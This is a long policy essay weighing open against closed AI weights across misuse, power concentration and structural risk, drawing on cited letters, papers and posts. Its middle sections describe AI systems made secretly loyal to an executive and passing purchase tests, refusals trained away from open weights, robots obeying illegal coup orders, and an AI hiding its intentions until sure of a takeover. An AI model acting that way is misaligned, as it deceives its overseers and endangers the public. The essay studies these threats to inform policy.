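*Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter of July 24, 2026, signed by NVIDIA, Microsoft, Meta and other companies, mainly argues about misuse that a release that helps attackers may still be worthwhile if it helps defenders more. The signers admit that developers lose control of released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that when attackers use advanced AI, defenders need comparably capable models to detect and respond to attacks, and that a few closed models would be single points of failure.

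Dario Amodei, whose company sells closed models, answered within days in a statement published by Anthropic. He agrees with much of the letter but not with its assumption that broad access must help defenders more than attackers. His counterexample is biology, where a sufficiently capable model might let people quickly turn viruses into pandemic weapons using widely available materials, while defending against them would take years even in the best case.

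The signers' example is cyberattacks and Amodei's is disease, so both could be right. In cybersecurity, an attacker needs only one flaw that works and can fail many times, while a hospital may take months to install a fix. But defenders can inspect their own code and run the same tools on it before anyone attacks. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) set AI agents against each other in contests where each had to break into others' computers and protect its own. When a successful defense also required keeping the computers' services running, the difference between attack and defense was not statistically significant. This result weakens the claim that attackers must win, but it is far from proof that the two sides are equal, partly because the contests did not include the delays hospitals have in installing fixes.

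Biology looks worse for defenders because they can't send out a vaccine the way they send out a software patch. In an essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei says biology worries him by far the most, and suggests that unskilled, disturbed attackers might benefit most from AI's help. Attackers still have to obtain materials, use specialized equipment and master techniques that are hard to learn from text, so even complete instructions from a model may not be enough. A randomized trial with novices has tested part of this.

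A developer can't restrict published weights to cybersecurity. The same weights that help a hospital find flaws in its software also help someone else work on a pathogen, so the balance between attackers and defenders in the most dangerous field may decide whether weights should be published, even if defenders have the advantage in every other field. An exception would be a model whose dangerous biological knowledge had been removed in a way that users couldn't reverse. Researchers are trying to build such models.

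*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models the dispute mathematically. Withholding an AI model delays only the people who can't get a substitute. A spy agency or a criminal group may steal weights, buy access through a middleman or use a foreign model, while volunteers who maintain free software often can't. In the paper's baseline, sophisticated attackers take an average of 1.05 years to find a substitute, and defenders take 1.43 years. After one year, attackers have a 61% chance of having found one, compared with 50% for defenders. Immediate release would have raised both chances of access to 100%, a larger increase for the defenders.

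Different numbers reverse this result. If attackers need five years on average to find a substitute and defenders need eight months, release adds 3.7 times as much capability to attackers as to defenders after one year. Opportunists, who cannot find a substitute, gain almost the full benefit of any release.

Commey compares four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing weights with default safeguards comes out best in 44% of them, giving selected defenders early access before publication in 31%, keeping the model closed in 18%, and publishing with minimal restrictions in 7%. These percentages are shares of the combinations tested, not probabilities that each policy is right. The share for keeping the model closed rises to 32% when Commey widens the ranges of the assumptions. Nobody has measured the most important inputs. How the results vary with the harm from opportunistic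 misuse is more informative than the overall shares. Keeping the model closed comes out best in 2.5% of cases where that harm is lowest and in 38% where it is highest.

The mapping from misuse to closed models therefore fails the test set out at the start. Two people can be equally afraid of misuse but favor opposite policies because they disagree about how many attackers are opportunists or how soon defenders would get a substitute.

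One possible compromise is to give defenders early access. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* proposes something similar, giving trusted public-interest institutions advanced capabilities before a crisis. But a head start helps only if defenders finish deploying their protection before attackers find a substitute and before the weights become public. With Commey's baseline numbers, where deployment takes about five months on average, a one-year window gives defenders a 70% chance of finishing in time. If deployment takes two years, as it might for a vaccine, the chance drops to 26%. Early access therefore works best in cybersecurity, where the case for restriction was already weaker.

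### Resilience instead of nonproliferation

In their essays for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the main defenses should be outside the model, because a model often can't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Someone who wants to trick an employee into revealing a password might ask a model to summarize a social media profile, then to write a persuasive email. Each request is harmless on its own, and only the attacker knows how the results will be combined. A model that refused all such requests would be useless for marketing. Email filters, safer browsers and staff training work against the attack no matter which model or person wrote the email.

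They would defend against biological attacks in a similar way. Companies that synthesize DNA could screen orders better, governments could track dangerous materials, and trusted experts could look for gaps by trying to make dangerous compounds with AI's help. These measures would also stop attackers who don't use AI.

They object to nonproliferation partly because it would gain so little time. They estimate that publicly available models trail the best ones by a few months at most. In July 2026 results reported by Commey, Britain's AI Security Institute found leading open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity. Stopping diffusion for longer would require licensing model releases, limiting paid access, and perhaps restricting where researchers may travel. Nuclear nonproliferation had a physical bottleneck in enriched uranium, whereas a cheaper training method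 could defeat controls on AI. The damage would then be greater if society had neglected its other defenses in the meantime.

Advocates of distributed control also have a precedent. Programs that find software flaws automatically have outperformed unaided humans for years, and anyone can download them. Both attackers and defenders used them, and they became standard defensive tools. The Knight First Amendment Institute's follow-up essay acknowledges that such transitions were painful, and that for a while teenagers could knock major websites offline. A comparable period of adjustment in biology could do far more harm.

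Restriction and resilience are easier to combine than this suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that testing models before release could give defenders more time, and someone who wants dangerous models kept closed can also support DNA screening. The two approaches compete mainly for attention and political will, and the follow-up essay acknowledges that resilience is at a disadvantage there. Resilience needs legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, which the US government often struggles to deliver, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a handful of AI companies. If governments won't build resilience, the case for restriction gets stronger, even for someone who prefers resilience.

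### Whether misuse would give warning

Scott Alexander, the blogger who helped write Plan A, worries about misuse but sees little reason to restrict open weights yet. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten in August 2026, he argues that governments hate preparing for disasters and tend to overreact after the first one. He concludes that campaigners should use their political capital to push for early action only where acting after the first disaster would be too late.

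AI takeover passes that test, in his view, because a clever system would hide its intentions until it was sure of winning. Hacking fails it because governments would act long before the internet collapsed if criminals used open models to do billions of dollars of damage. He expects bioterrorism to give warning too. The median death toll of the attacks by non-state groups that Wikipedia lists is zero, and AI would make such attacks twice as effective before it made them a thousand times as effective. An AI-assisted anthrax mailing that killed two people would cause a panic and a ban.

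Alexander considers the strongest objection to be that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that nobody may attempt an attack between the doubling and the thousandfold increase. If attempts occur at random, once every two years on average, and the interval lasts one year, the chance of no attempt, and so of no warning, is 61%. He replies that AI would probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier. With four attempts a year, the chance of no warning drops to about 2%, so his reply works if AI greatly increases the number of attempts. He adds that hacking alone should get the public's attention.

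A release is also permanent, so a ban after the first attack would stop new releases but leave the old weights in circulation. If the attacker used a weak model and developers had not yet published anything much stronger, the attack would be an early enough warning. If stronger weights were already public, people would have to rely on defenses that don't involve the model. Alexander's argument therefore works better if open models improve in small steps than if a single release makes a large jump.

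Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, reaches a similar policy from a grimmer estimate of the harm. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025), he guesses that publishing the weights of models able to give amateurs significant help with biological weapons would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation. Most of those expected deaths come from an added chance, somewhat more than 0.1% a year, of a pandemic like Covid. If his estimate is right, such a pandemic might be the first serious warning.

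Greenblatt nevertheless thinks such releases are probably beneficial on balance. He puts the risk of AI takeover at roughly 30%, and expects open weights to reduce it by letting outside researchers study models closely and by raising public awareness of what AI can do. He won't campaign for the releases, because the deaths are a serious harm and the benefit is uncertain, but he advises people who worry about takeover not to campaign against them. His view would change once models could speed up AI research by around half or copy themselves and survive without human help. In this argument, fear of misalignment is the reason to tolerate open models, although misalignment and misuse are both usually thought to favor closed ones.

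### When alignment makes misuse easier

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that efforts against misalignment can make misuse worse, because a terrorist can do little with a system that ignores instructions or pursues its own goals. The techniques that make a system predictable and obedient also make it useful to everyone who can give it orders.

One common technique has people rate a model's answers and trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. Companies use it to make models helpful, honest and harmless. Harmlessness is supposed to limit the other two qualities, but users keep finding ways around it. When they do, the model's training in helpfulness and honesty makes it try hard to answer dangerous questions correctly. Another technique directly changes a model's internal activity, for example to make it more honest, but anyone with the model's weights can use the same method to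 make it less honest.

Some safety researchers want systems to be "corrigible", meaning that people can change their goals after training. This lets people correct a system that has the wrong goals, but it also lets whoever controls the system give it worse ones. A system that reliably resisted misuse would be safer against criminals, but more dangerous if its own judgment were bad.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that this tradeoff doesn't always hold, because some measures reduce one risk without raising the other. Research on keeping models reliable under unusual inputs makes them harder to trick and gives attackers little help. External risk assessments, rules requiring companies to verify their customers' identities, and a slower race between developers could reduce both risks. Nearly all of these measures are forms of oversight, and none requires having only one developer.

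The paper also separates misuse by users from misuse by designers, who can retrain a system to serve them no matter how well it resists everyone else. Closing the weights stops others from retraining the system but leaves designers able to do so.

### When the misuser is a state or a large company

Almost all the arguments so far for closed models assume a small attacker who can't build a frontier model and needs someone else's. In his 2024 talk, Ngo points out that military programs, not terrorists, have probably built most of the worst biological weapons. A state with such a program will have capable AI whether or not anybody publishes weights. Open models add nothing to its attack and might help everybody else prepare a defense, so the fear of biological misuse favors openness when the attacker is a state.

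Commey's equations give the same result. If a hostile state already has an adequate substitute, withholding a model doesn't change that state's capability, but it does deprive defenders of tools. Keeping the model closed is then justified only if the harm this prevents from opportunists, plus the risk of rare disasters, exceeds what defenders lose.

Ngo proposes replacing the distinction between misuse and misalignment with the concept of "misaligned coalitions", groups of humans and AI systems that try to grab power illegitimately. These range from small coalitions, such as a terrorist cell with a chatbot, to large ones, such as a government or a law-breaking corporation with many AI agents. He argues that it often doesn't matter whether the humans or the AI systems are in charge. People fear decentralized AI if they worry about small coalitions and centralized AI if they worry about large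 ones.

This regrouping predicts recommendations about openness better than the word "misuse" does. It also explains how two people can agree that misuse is the main danger and still disagree about everything else, if one is thinking of a cult and the other of an army. It is less helpful for choosing a technical remedy, because retraining a misaligned system and arresting its accomplices are different jobs. It also doesn't settle how many developers there should be. In Anthropic's July statement, Amodei's primary concern is an authoritarian government that builds more powerful AI than the United States has. He thinks it doesn't matter whether that government's models are open, since it might give the most dangerous one only to its army and secret police. His remedy is to deny such governments advanced chips, which would reduce the number of frontier developers without closing any model.

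For models not built by a hostile state, Amodei opposes a ban on open weights and wants mandatory tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He says that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would be pointless because terrorists are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. The tests would have to be global to be effective, and he thinks China might agree to limited cooperation because it doesn't want a pandemic either. Fear of small attackers thus leads him to support a common rule much like the one that many people who fear misalignment want.

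Closed models don't stop an army, but open models may not either, because defenders need hardware and skilled people as well as weights. This weakens the case for openness as a defense against large actors. For example, the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, but it recommends running the model on at least 64 specialized chips, which a government can easily get and a small hospital can't.

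## The argument from concentration of power

Seizing a country has always taken many willing people. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. A few battalions have sometimes been enough, but those soldiers had to agree to take part, and the rest of the army had to stay out of the way. Mature democracies rarely have coups because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect others to do the same.

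Staying in power takes people too. In *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (2026), the political scientist Seva Gunitsky explains that a dictator needs police officers, censors and bureaucrats, but the most capable of them are also the most dangerous to the dictator. A general who wins wars, for example, is well placed to start a coup. Dictators therefore tend to pick loyal but mediocre people, so their governments work badly. Gunitsky and the security expert Bruce Schneier argue that dictators could use AI to watch their subordinates more closely, for example with a system that detects a change in a local official's spending, or to replace them altogether.

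Power is still fairly spread out today. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, no country earns more than a quarter of world GDP and no company earns as much as 1%. Some people who might benefit from more concentrated power think it could happen. The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026) reports that Altman, the head of OpenAI, described a future in which one company becomes powerful enough to shut out every competitor.

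People who fear a concentration of power usually recommend many developers, open weights and divided oversight. How much each measure helps depends on who would seize power and how.

### Three routes to a coup

Forethought considers AI systems that are better than top human experts at weapons design, hacking, strategy and similar skills. It describes three ways such systems could help a small group, or even one person, take over a country, and a plotter could combine these methods.

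One way AI could help a leader seize power is by replacing people with AI systems that obey a single leader. Forethought describes a scenario in which a military buys robot soldiers during a crisis. The head of state is formally the commander-in-chief, and so has a legitimate claim to the robots' obedience. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but in their hurry they don't specify which takes priority when the two conflict. The robots will then obey some illegal orders, including orders that help with a coup.

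The proposed remedies are mostly rules about command. Military systems should refuse illegal orders, and no one person should control enough of them to take over. Each human officer could command a small group of robots, or a large group could require approval from several people before acting. Forethought also suggests, more speculatively, that autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens, so that only human soldiers could be used to put down a domestic uprising.

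These are all forms of oversight, and a military could follow or ignore such rules whether it has one supplier or ten. The rules are also hard to write, because somebody has to decide whom the robots should believe if a president and a court disagree about what is legal. Forethought considers training AI systems to defer to a committee that interprets the law, but points out that the committee could then stage a coup itself. Courts can't do that today, because the army would probably ignore a supreme court that declared itself the government.

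A second route is hidden loyalty. Forethought worries most about a chief executive who has replaced the company's engineers with AI systems that follow orders. The executive tells these systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him or her, that generation does the same to its successors, and eventually the military buys drones that will one day obey the executive. Testing the drones before purchase might be too late, because the systems that designed them could have worked hard to make them pass. Such a plan would have been hard to carry out with the technology of April 2025, when Forethought was writing. It would have required a lot of technical work that colleagues would notice, and the hidden goals that researchers had trained into models were easy to discover.

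Forethought wants independent auditors to see a model's internals, its training data and the code that produced it. It would also divide development among several teams and store a digital fingerprint of the finished weights, so that people could detect tampering. These measures again concern oversight, but Forethought also wants a military to get its AI from several developers, so that no single developer could corrupt the whole force.

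The need to audit AI for hidden loyalties is the clearest case for having many frontier developers. An auditor needs AI about as good as the system under inspection, and rival developers have it. A lone project would have to audit itself, perhaps using systems with the same hidden loyalty. But having several suppliers doesn't provide enough protection if they all rely on the same AI. If five drone manufacturers use one company's AI to design their drones, that company could corrupt all five. Even three independent suppliers might not be enough. If one corrupted its third of a country's military robots, it would control far more than a few battalions, and the country's safety would depend on whether the other two thirds stepped in.

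The third route is access to capabilities that nobody else can match. A few executives or officials might use them to hack into military robots, secretly build drones in automated factories, win elections, or find legal loopholes. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a company automates its research and then much of industry. When the government tries to break it up, the chief executive orders the company's robots to manufacture an army of tiny drones.

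To limit concentration of power, Forethought would share different AI capabilities with different people. Most strategic advice could go to the public. Hacking tools should go first to the people who secure critical systems. AI research capabilities should go to employees and auditors, so that no executive can outmatch them. Weapons research should not spread widely, but several government bodies should supervise it.

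| Route | Main remedies | What the remedies change |
|---|---|---|
| Workforce loyal to one leader | Systems that refuse illegal orders; command divided among officials | Oversight |
| Hidden loyalties | Independent audits; divided control of training; several AI suppliers | Oversight and number of developers |
| Exclusive access | Capabilities shared with employees, auditors, legislators and, where safe, the public | Openness and oversight |

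None of these remedies requires a developer to publish a model's weights. Publishing them would undermine one remedy, training models to refuse to help with a coup, because anyone with the weights can train that refusal away. Forethought therefore wants security tight enough to stop a company's senior executives from obtaining a model without safeguards. To address exclusive access, it recommends wide, monitored use of closed models.

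Cotra, who worries about both misalignment and company power, proposes something similar. She considers keeping several companies at the same level, but thinks this would be hard to arrange and would leave each company less time to make its systems safe. She would rather require companies to sell any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law instead of the company. Outsiders would have to verify both. This would reduce the leader's advantage without increasing the number of developers.

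A leader powerful enough to seize a country might also be powerful enough to scrap the safeguards. Forethought admits this but gives several reasons to expect the safeguards to help anyway. A government can't rewrite a company's terms of service on its own, and it's hard to find an excuse to remove a safeguard that barely reduces productivity. Many leaders might also take power if it were easy but not plan for years to get it. The argument about terms of service seems weakest, because governments can pressure suppliers. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, call the recent dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War a warning shot.

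### One Western project or several

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, which Forethought first published in December 2024 and describes as a rough research note, had already examined how racing, security against theft, and concentration of power would change if the West (in practice, mostly the United States) had one project instead of several.

Western companies would clearly race each other less if a merger left only one of them. The difference may be smaller than it looks, because teams inside a single project can compete, and regulation could slow down several companies without merging them. Competition can also improve safety. It gives companies an incentive to look for faults in each other's systems, to publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and to build safer products, provided customers want those products and can recognize them.

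A merger could either ease or intensify the race with China. It would pool the companies' chips, which should speed up American development. This might ease the race, because a country with a long lead could slow down when the technology becomes most dangerous. But a single project would probably be more bureaucratic and less inventive. China might respond by merging its own companies, possibly more efficiently, or by blockading Taiwan to slow the United States. And a government that had justified the merger by the need to beat China would find it politically difficult to pause, even with a comfortable lead.

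It is also unclear whether merging AI companies into one project would make their model weights harder to steal. A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail, more money to spend on them and easier access to the government's best protection. But it would also be a more attractive target, so attacks might come earlier and from more capable thieves. Even without a merger, the government could help several companies protect their weights, or require them to do so. A merged project that grew much larger than the companies it replaced might even be more exposed, since each employee and building gives thieves another way in. Forethought concludes that a merger is more likely to stop minor thieves than to stop China, which has the resources to keep trying and would have a stronger motive if the companies merged.

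The overall effect of centralization seems clear for only one variable, concentration of power, which it would increase. A single project would control more resources than any one company does now. It would have no competitors with the expertise and motive to expose wrongdoing, and no commercial reason to sell its best systems soon or cheaply. It would also be closer to the government, because the president can work much more closely with one project than with five. The company and the government, which might otherwise check each other, would become less independent.

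The project could limit the damage by letting many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them, and the law could help by forbidding the project to lobby or buy media companies. Forethought objects that a government could reverse these policies. Competing companies, by contrast, sell their products because they would otherwise go out of business.

The note's best guess is that a single project would be bad on balance because it would concentrate power, but it repeatedly describes this conclusion as very uncertain. The conclusion could change if the government proved unable to secure several projects or regulate the race between them, or if China responded slowly to a merger. It could also change with a convincing design for a safe single project or a higher estimate of the danger from misalignment, which the note puts below 10%.

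That last condition matters a lot. Suppose a merger would cut the risk of an AI takeover by a fifth and add four percentage points to the risk of a dictatorship. For someone who puts the takeover risk at 8%, the merger removes only 1.6 points of that risk, so it is a bad idea. For someone who puts it at 50%, the merger removes ten points, which outweighs the four it adds. These two people can disagree about whether to merge even if they fear dictatorship equally and agree about what a merger would do. Forethought also doubts that a merger would cut the takeover risk much.

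According to the note, the difference between good and bad versions of each arrangement matters more than the choice between them. Two of its suggestions mix centralized and distributed control. In one, a central project would do only the initial training and safety testing, and private companies would adapt and sell models nearly as good as its best. In the other, several companies would keep developing AI, but each would need a central body's approval to train a much more capable system. The note also suggests making a leading developer sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one, to keep it from getting too far ahead. That would spread weights among developers without releasing them to the public.

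Some people support a merger because they think it is coming anyway and want to shape it early, but Forethought disagrees that it is inevitable. Rising costs push toward fewer projects, but the market can still support two if revenues are more than double the cost of training. Governments can also get heavily involved through contracts, as they do with weapons manufacturers, without taking over development.

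### Who would seize power

People who fear concentrated power may fear that a company, their own government or a foreign government will hold it. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) tries to estimate how much each contributes to the risk. The post gives about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend.

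Most of this risk involves presidents, prime ministers and dictators. In the two most likely routes, an autocracy pulls ahead of the democracies in AI, or a democracy's leader allies with a leading AI company. Company leaders account for only about 8 of the 23 percentage points, mainly because a company's own government could notice its growing power and stop it.

These numbers are largely nonplus's own judgment. They combine gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates, and the ranges are wide. They also assume that superintelligence comes this century with alignment solved. If the chance of that is 50%, these futures contribute about 12 percentage points to the overall risk. The ranking of the routes may be more useful than the totals, but it is also disputable. Cotra thinks a company whose AI research suddenly accelerates could plausibly develop weapons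 that threaten the US military. The low figure for companies depends on the government noticing in time, and Forethought pointed out in April 2025 that no law required companies to disclose what their internal models could do.

If the ranking is roughly right, having more companies protects less than it first appears to. Rival companies can expose or resist a chief executive who wants to take over, but they are much less of an obstacle to a president who can use emergency powers against all of them at once. More companies could even help a president who needs just one willing partner. If each company independently has a 20% chance of agreeing to help, the chance that at least one agrees is 49% with three companies and 89% with ten. The other companies might still resist with their own systems, but only if the willing partner isn't far ahead and the president hasn't shut them down.

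If extra competitors halved the risk from company leaders, the total would fall from 23% to 19%. Better checks on governments that cut the other 15 points by a third would lower the total from 23% to 18%. By this estimate, a fairly modest improvement in the checks on governments would reduce the total more than halving the risk from company leaders, although most public discussion of concentrated AI power is about companies.

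Dividing oversight and access among state bodies is the most direct way to get such an improvement. Forethought would give legislators from all major parties, auditors, and employees of the AI project the same access to strategic AI as the head of state. Where that is too dangerous, these groups should at least see records of how officials use it. A president planning to exploit a legal loophole would then face opponents whose AI systems could find the same loophole. The groups with access have to include members of the opposition, since a legislature run by the president's own party may not want to investigate.

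Wider access gives spies and terrorists more people they could bribe. Forethought considers access for a single actor the worst arrangement for preventing a coup, and public access the worst for keeping dangerous capabilities from terrorists. Giving access to a few hundred people in rival institutions would be a compromise. Access could be divided this way whether there is one project or many, and even if the weights are completely closed.

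Checks in Washington can't restrain a foreign autocracy, however. Someone who fears concentrated power might want to slow the autocracy down by denying it chips, as Amodei does, or even to merge the democracies' AI companies if that would keep them ahead. Forethought doubts that a merger would keep them ahead, because China would respond, but people who disagree about China's response can be equally afraid of dictatorship. The usual view that this fear favors having many developers therefore assumes that the likely dictator is domestic.

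Some power could also shift without anybody seizing it. Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote Forethought's analysis of a single project, said in an 80,000 Hours interview that AI could weaken the public economically and make it harder for people to see what is happening, both of which would make a later power grab easier. Forethought's report on coups compares the economic effect to the "resource curse", in which governments that live off oil revenue become less accountable because they don't depend on taxing their citizens. A government that lives off taxes on AI companies could become less accountable in the same way, and the number of companies it taxed would make little difference.

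### Whether open weights distribute power

Ramez Naam, a technologist and science fiction author, argues in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026) that concentrated power is the greatest risk from AI and that broad access is the best protection. His argument is influenced by his birth in Egypt under a dictatorship and his thirteen years at Microsoft. Operating systems tend toward monopoly because people are stuck with the one their programs run on. Naam thinks AI models don't lock people in this way, so anyone who dislikes one provider can easily switch to another. He considers competition between several closed developers much safer than a single laboratory, and thinks open weights add further protection.

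Open weights offer an independence that competition between closed companies can't, because people who run downloaded weights don't rely on a provider that might raise its price or change how its model behaves. *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026), from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes AI as a tool of repression, but also as one that activists use to organize and to expose corruption. A president could order ten closed companies to cut those activists off, but seizing thousands of private copies would be much harder.

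In *Two AI Futures to Choose From* (2026), Naam argues for a "Plural" world, in which nearly everyone has powerful AI, over a "Singleton" world, whose safety depends on one well-designed AI. He expects accidents and malicious use in the plural world, as with earlier technologies, but puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks AI is too dangerous to distribute this widely. He would reconsider if he believed that a model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction, so people who already believe that can reject his conclusion even if they accept everything he writes about dictators.

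The main practical objection is that AI's power depends on chips as well as weights. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could run millions or billions of copies of a system as good as a human expert. If a company with a million chips publishes its model, a university with a hundred chips no longer depends on the company for access, but it can do only a ten-thousandth as much with the model.

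Open-weight models also lag behind the best ones. *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* (danielms, 2026) argues that training and AI research need enormous computing power and that frontier developers' internal systems are far ahead of open-weight models, probably by a growing margin. danielms, who works at a company that serves open-weight models, concludes that governments should stop frontier development and needn't ban open weights. But if this is true, open weights do little to restrain whoever leads. Last year's model may be good enough for an activist, but it may not be for a legislature trying to detect a coup planned with this year's model. Cotra's rule that companies must sell their internal models would address that gap, but the companies could still cut buyers off.

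Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who is now OpenAI's director of strategic futures, believes that open weights would eventually concentrate power. He made the argument in July 2026 after Moonshot released Kimi K3, which he found about as good at programming as the best public models from early that year. In the central passage, reproduced in BuzzMachine's *AI Communism*, Ball says he thinks a likely outcome of a world dominated by open-weight models is "full AI communism", in which the state provides AI as public infrastructure. He also thinks open weights discourage investment in frontier models. His reasoning seems to be that companies won't pay for training if anyone can use the result for free, which would leave only governments to pay. If he is right, open weights would reduce the number of frontier developers to one per country, controlled by the head of government.

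BuzzMachine mostly mocks the warning as shrill. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) answers it in more detail, arguing that a product can become cheap and interchangeable without the state having to supply it, as happened with open-source software. The free operating system Linux copied many functions of Windows, yet private companies built Android and much of the cloud-computing business on it. Stout also sees a contradiction in Ball's position. If customers still pay for the best models, he argues, free ones that lag behind don't threaten investment much, and if customers prefer the free ones, the best models weren't worth their price.

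Stout is right that state provision doesn't follow automatically, but his dilemma leaves out timing. Suppose a model costs $5 billion to develop and earns $1 billion a month until a free model catches up. With a six-month lead the developer makes a profit, but with a three-month lead it loses $2 billion, even though customers were happy to pay. Ball's prediction therefore depends on how quickly open models catch up and how much the leaders can earn in the meantime. The comparison with Linux is also imperfect, because thousands of programmers could each contribute a little to Linux, whereas somebody has to pay for a large training run all at once.

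That somebody could also be a company that sells chips or cloud computing, which gains when AI models are free because more people then need its main product. Stout describes this as a familiar business strategy, and it may be one reason NVIDIA signed the July letter in favor of open weights. He also warns that banning open-weight models would give a few American companies a legally protected market. But if free models are profitable mainly for the companies that own the computers, those companies decide which models get built and who can run them on a large scale. Open weights would then take power from the model developers and give much of it to the owners of the chips, who are also few.

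## The argument from structural risk

Structural risk covers outcomes that nobody has to plan. For example, power could pass from model developers to the owners of chips because each company made a sensible business decision. This risk fits the usual mapping of threat models to centralized or distributed control worst, because there is nobody to shut out. People who fear terrorists want to keep models away from them, and people who fear a coup want to keep exclusive capabilities away from presidents and chief executives. When the harm comes from the situation actors are in, whoever replaces an excluded actor faces the same pressures.

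*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) compares RAAPs to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It can be easier to change the whole group's mind than to stop one member.

The category also covers several mechanisms that call for different arrangements of control.

### Fewer competitors or a common rule

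Suppose two companies each want to test a new model for three months, but whichever releases first will win most of the customers. Each would wait if the other did, but neither will risk waiting alone, so both release untested models.

A merger would solve this by removing the rival, while a rule requiring three months of testing would remove the reward for skipping the tests. People easily confuse the two because both reduce competition in some sense. But the merged company would be free to test without being obliged to, and its managers may still hurry to please investors or beat a foreign company. The rule would oblige the companies to test and still let them compete over price and quality.

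A merger also has to be nearly complete, because even if ten companies became two, each could still lose customers to the other. A rule can work with ten companies if inspectors can catch violations at all of them, but it fails if one company cheats or operates beyond the inspectors' reach. Someone who doubts that inspection can work may therefore prefer a merger, while someone who distrusts the merged company will prefer the rule.

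Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, favor international rules. If breaking an agreement costs more than it gains, they argue, careful developers have the advantage. Their target is the view that a country, usually the United States, should hurry to build AGI before its rivals because the winner could dominate the world. They list five risks, each of which could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm:

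- Misaligned AGI takes over.
- Somebody uses aligned AGI to dominate the world.
- A country attacks a rival to stop it from getting AGI.
- Disruptions caused by AI accumulate until society collapses.
- People gradually hand over power to AI systems that all do what they are told.

Solving alignment removes only one of the five risks, takeover by misaligned AGI. Suppose, for illustration, that each risk has a 5% probability and that they are independent. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then 23%, and solving alignment lowers it to 19%. If racing doubles every risk, a country that races and solves alignment faces a 34% chance, which is worse than the 23% it would face if it didn't race and left alignment unsolved. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum claim that the five risks rest on different assumptions, which is weaker than claiming statistical independence, and they note that good news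 about misalignment may make misuse more likely.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also present the race as a game between two countries. In the version that supports racing, each country gets 3 points if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Racing is then the better choice whatever the other country does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cut the payoff when both race to 1, because of the five risks. They cut the payoff for racing alone to 3, because rivals might steal the leader's model or sabotage its data centers before it could dominate anyone. They raise the payoff for mutual restraint to 5, because cooperation would bring benefits of its own. With these payoffs, a country that expects the other to hold back does best by holding back too.

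Only the order of these numbers matters, but racing is still the better response to a rival that races, with a payoff of 1 against 0 for holding back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. They reply that no rival is certain to race, that racing makes a rival more likely to race, and that in 2025 there was little evidence of China pursuing an AGI race. Someone who thinks China will race regardless could accept all five risks and still want a national project. The fear of a race therefore supports a common rule only if there is some confidence that a rival will accept the rule and that inspectors can verify compliance.

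This fear is a reason to disclose enough about AI projects for rivals to check on each other, but it has little direct bearing on whether to publish weights.

### Gradual disempowerment

Competition among the users of AI could be as dangerous as competition among its developers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose control of its future without any AI system seizing power. Institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because institutions need people's work and cooperation. If AI can supply both, that need disappears.

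In the **economy**, people influence what gets produced by spending the money they earn from work. When Kulveit and colleagues wrote, consumer spending made up around 70% of US GDP, and labor had received around 60% of GDP for over a century. If companies can get the same work from AI for less, people earn less and lose some of that influence, and strikes and boycotts become less effective. People might still live comfortably on investments or government payments while a growing share of the economy went into projects that do nothing for them. In a worse version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and even necessities become unaffordable.

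*Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI alone. If those teams win by leaving the judgment to the AI, the values expressed in people's work could change while people still have jobs.

In **culture**, ideas have always needed people to spread them. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, which limited the damage. AI systems that write, recommend and read could spread ideas that do people no good. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and those texts ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of instructions could then make models from other companies behave like Sydney. It did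 little harm, but it spread partly because models could easily reproduce it.

States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Governments that wanted skilled workers and motivated armies had reasons to pay for schools and extend political rights. Those reasons would weaken if taxes came from AI companies instead of workers, as in the resource curse, or if AI replaced soldiers and officials. Governments might also use AI to predict protests and stop them before a crowd gathers. Elections could continue while officials relied on AI to draft laws that hardly anyone could understand.

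People would normally use one of these institutions to correct another, but that can just move the problem to a different institution. If the government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people depend on a government that no longer needs them. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) therefore proposes that governments tax AI early, while they still have an incentive to look after citizens.

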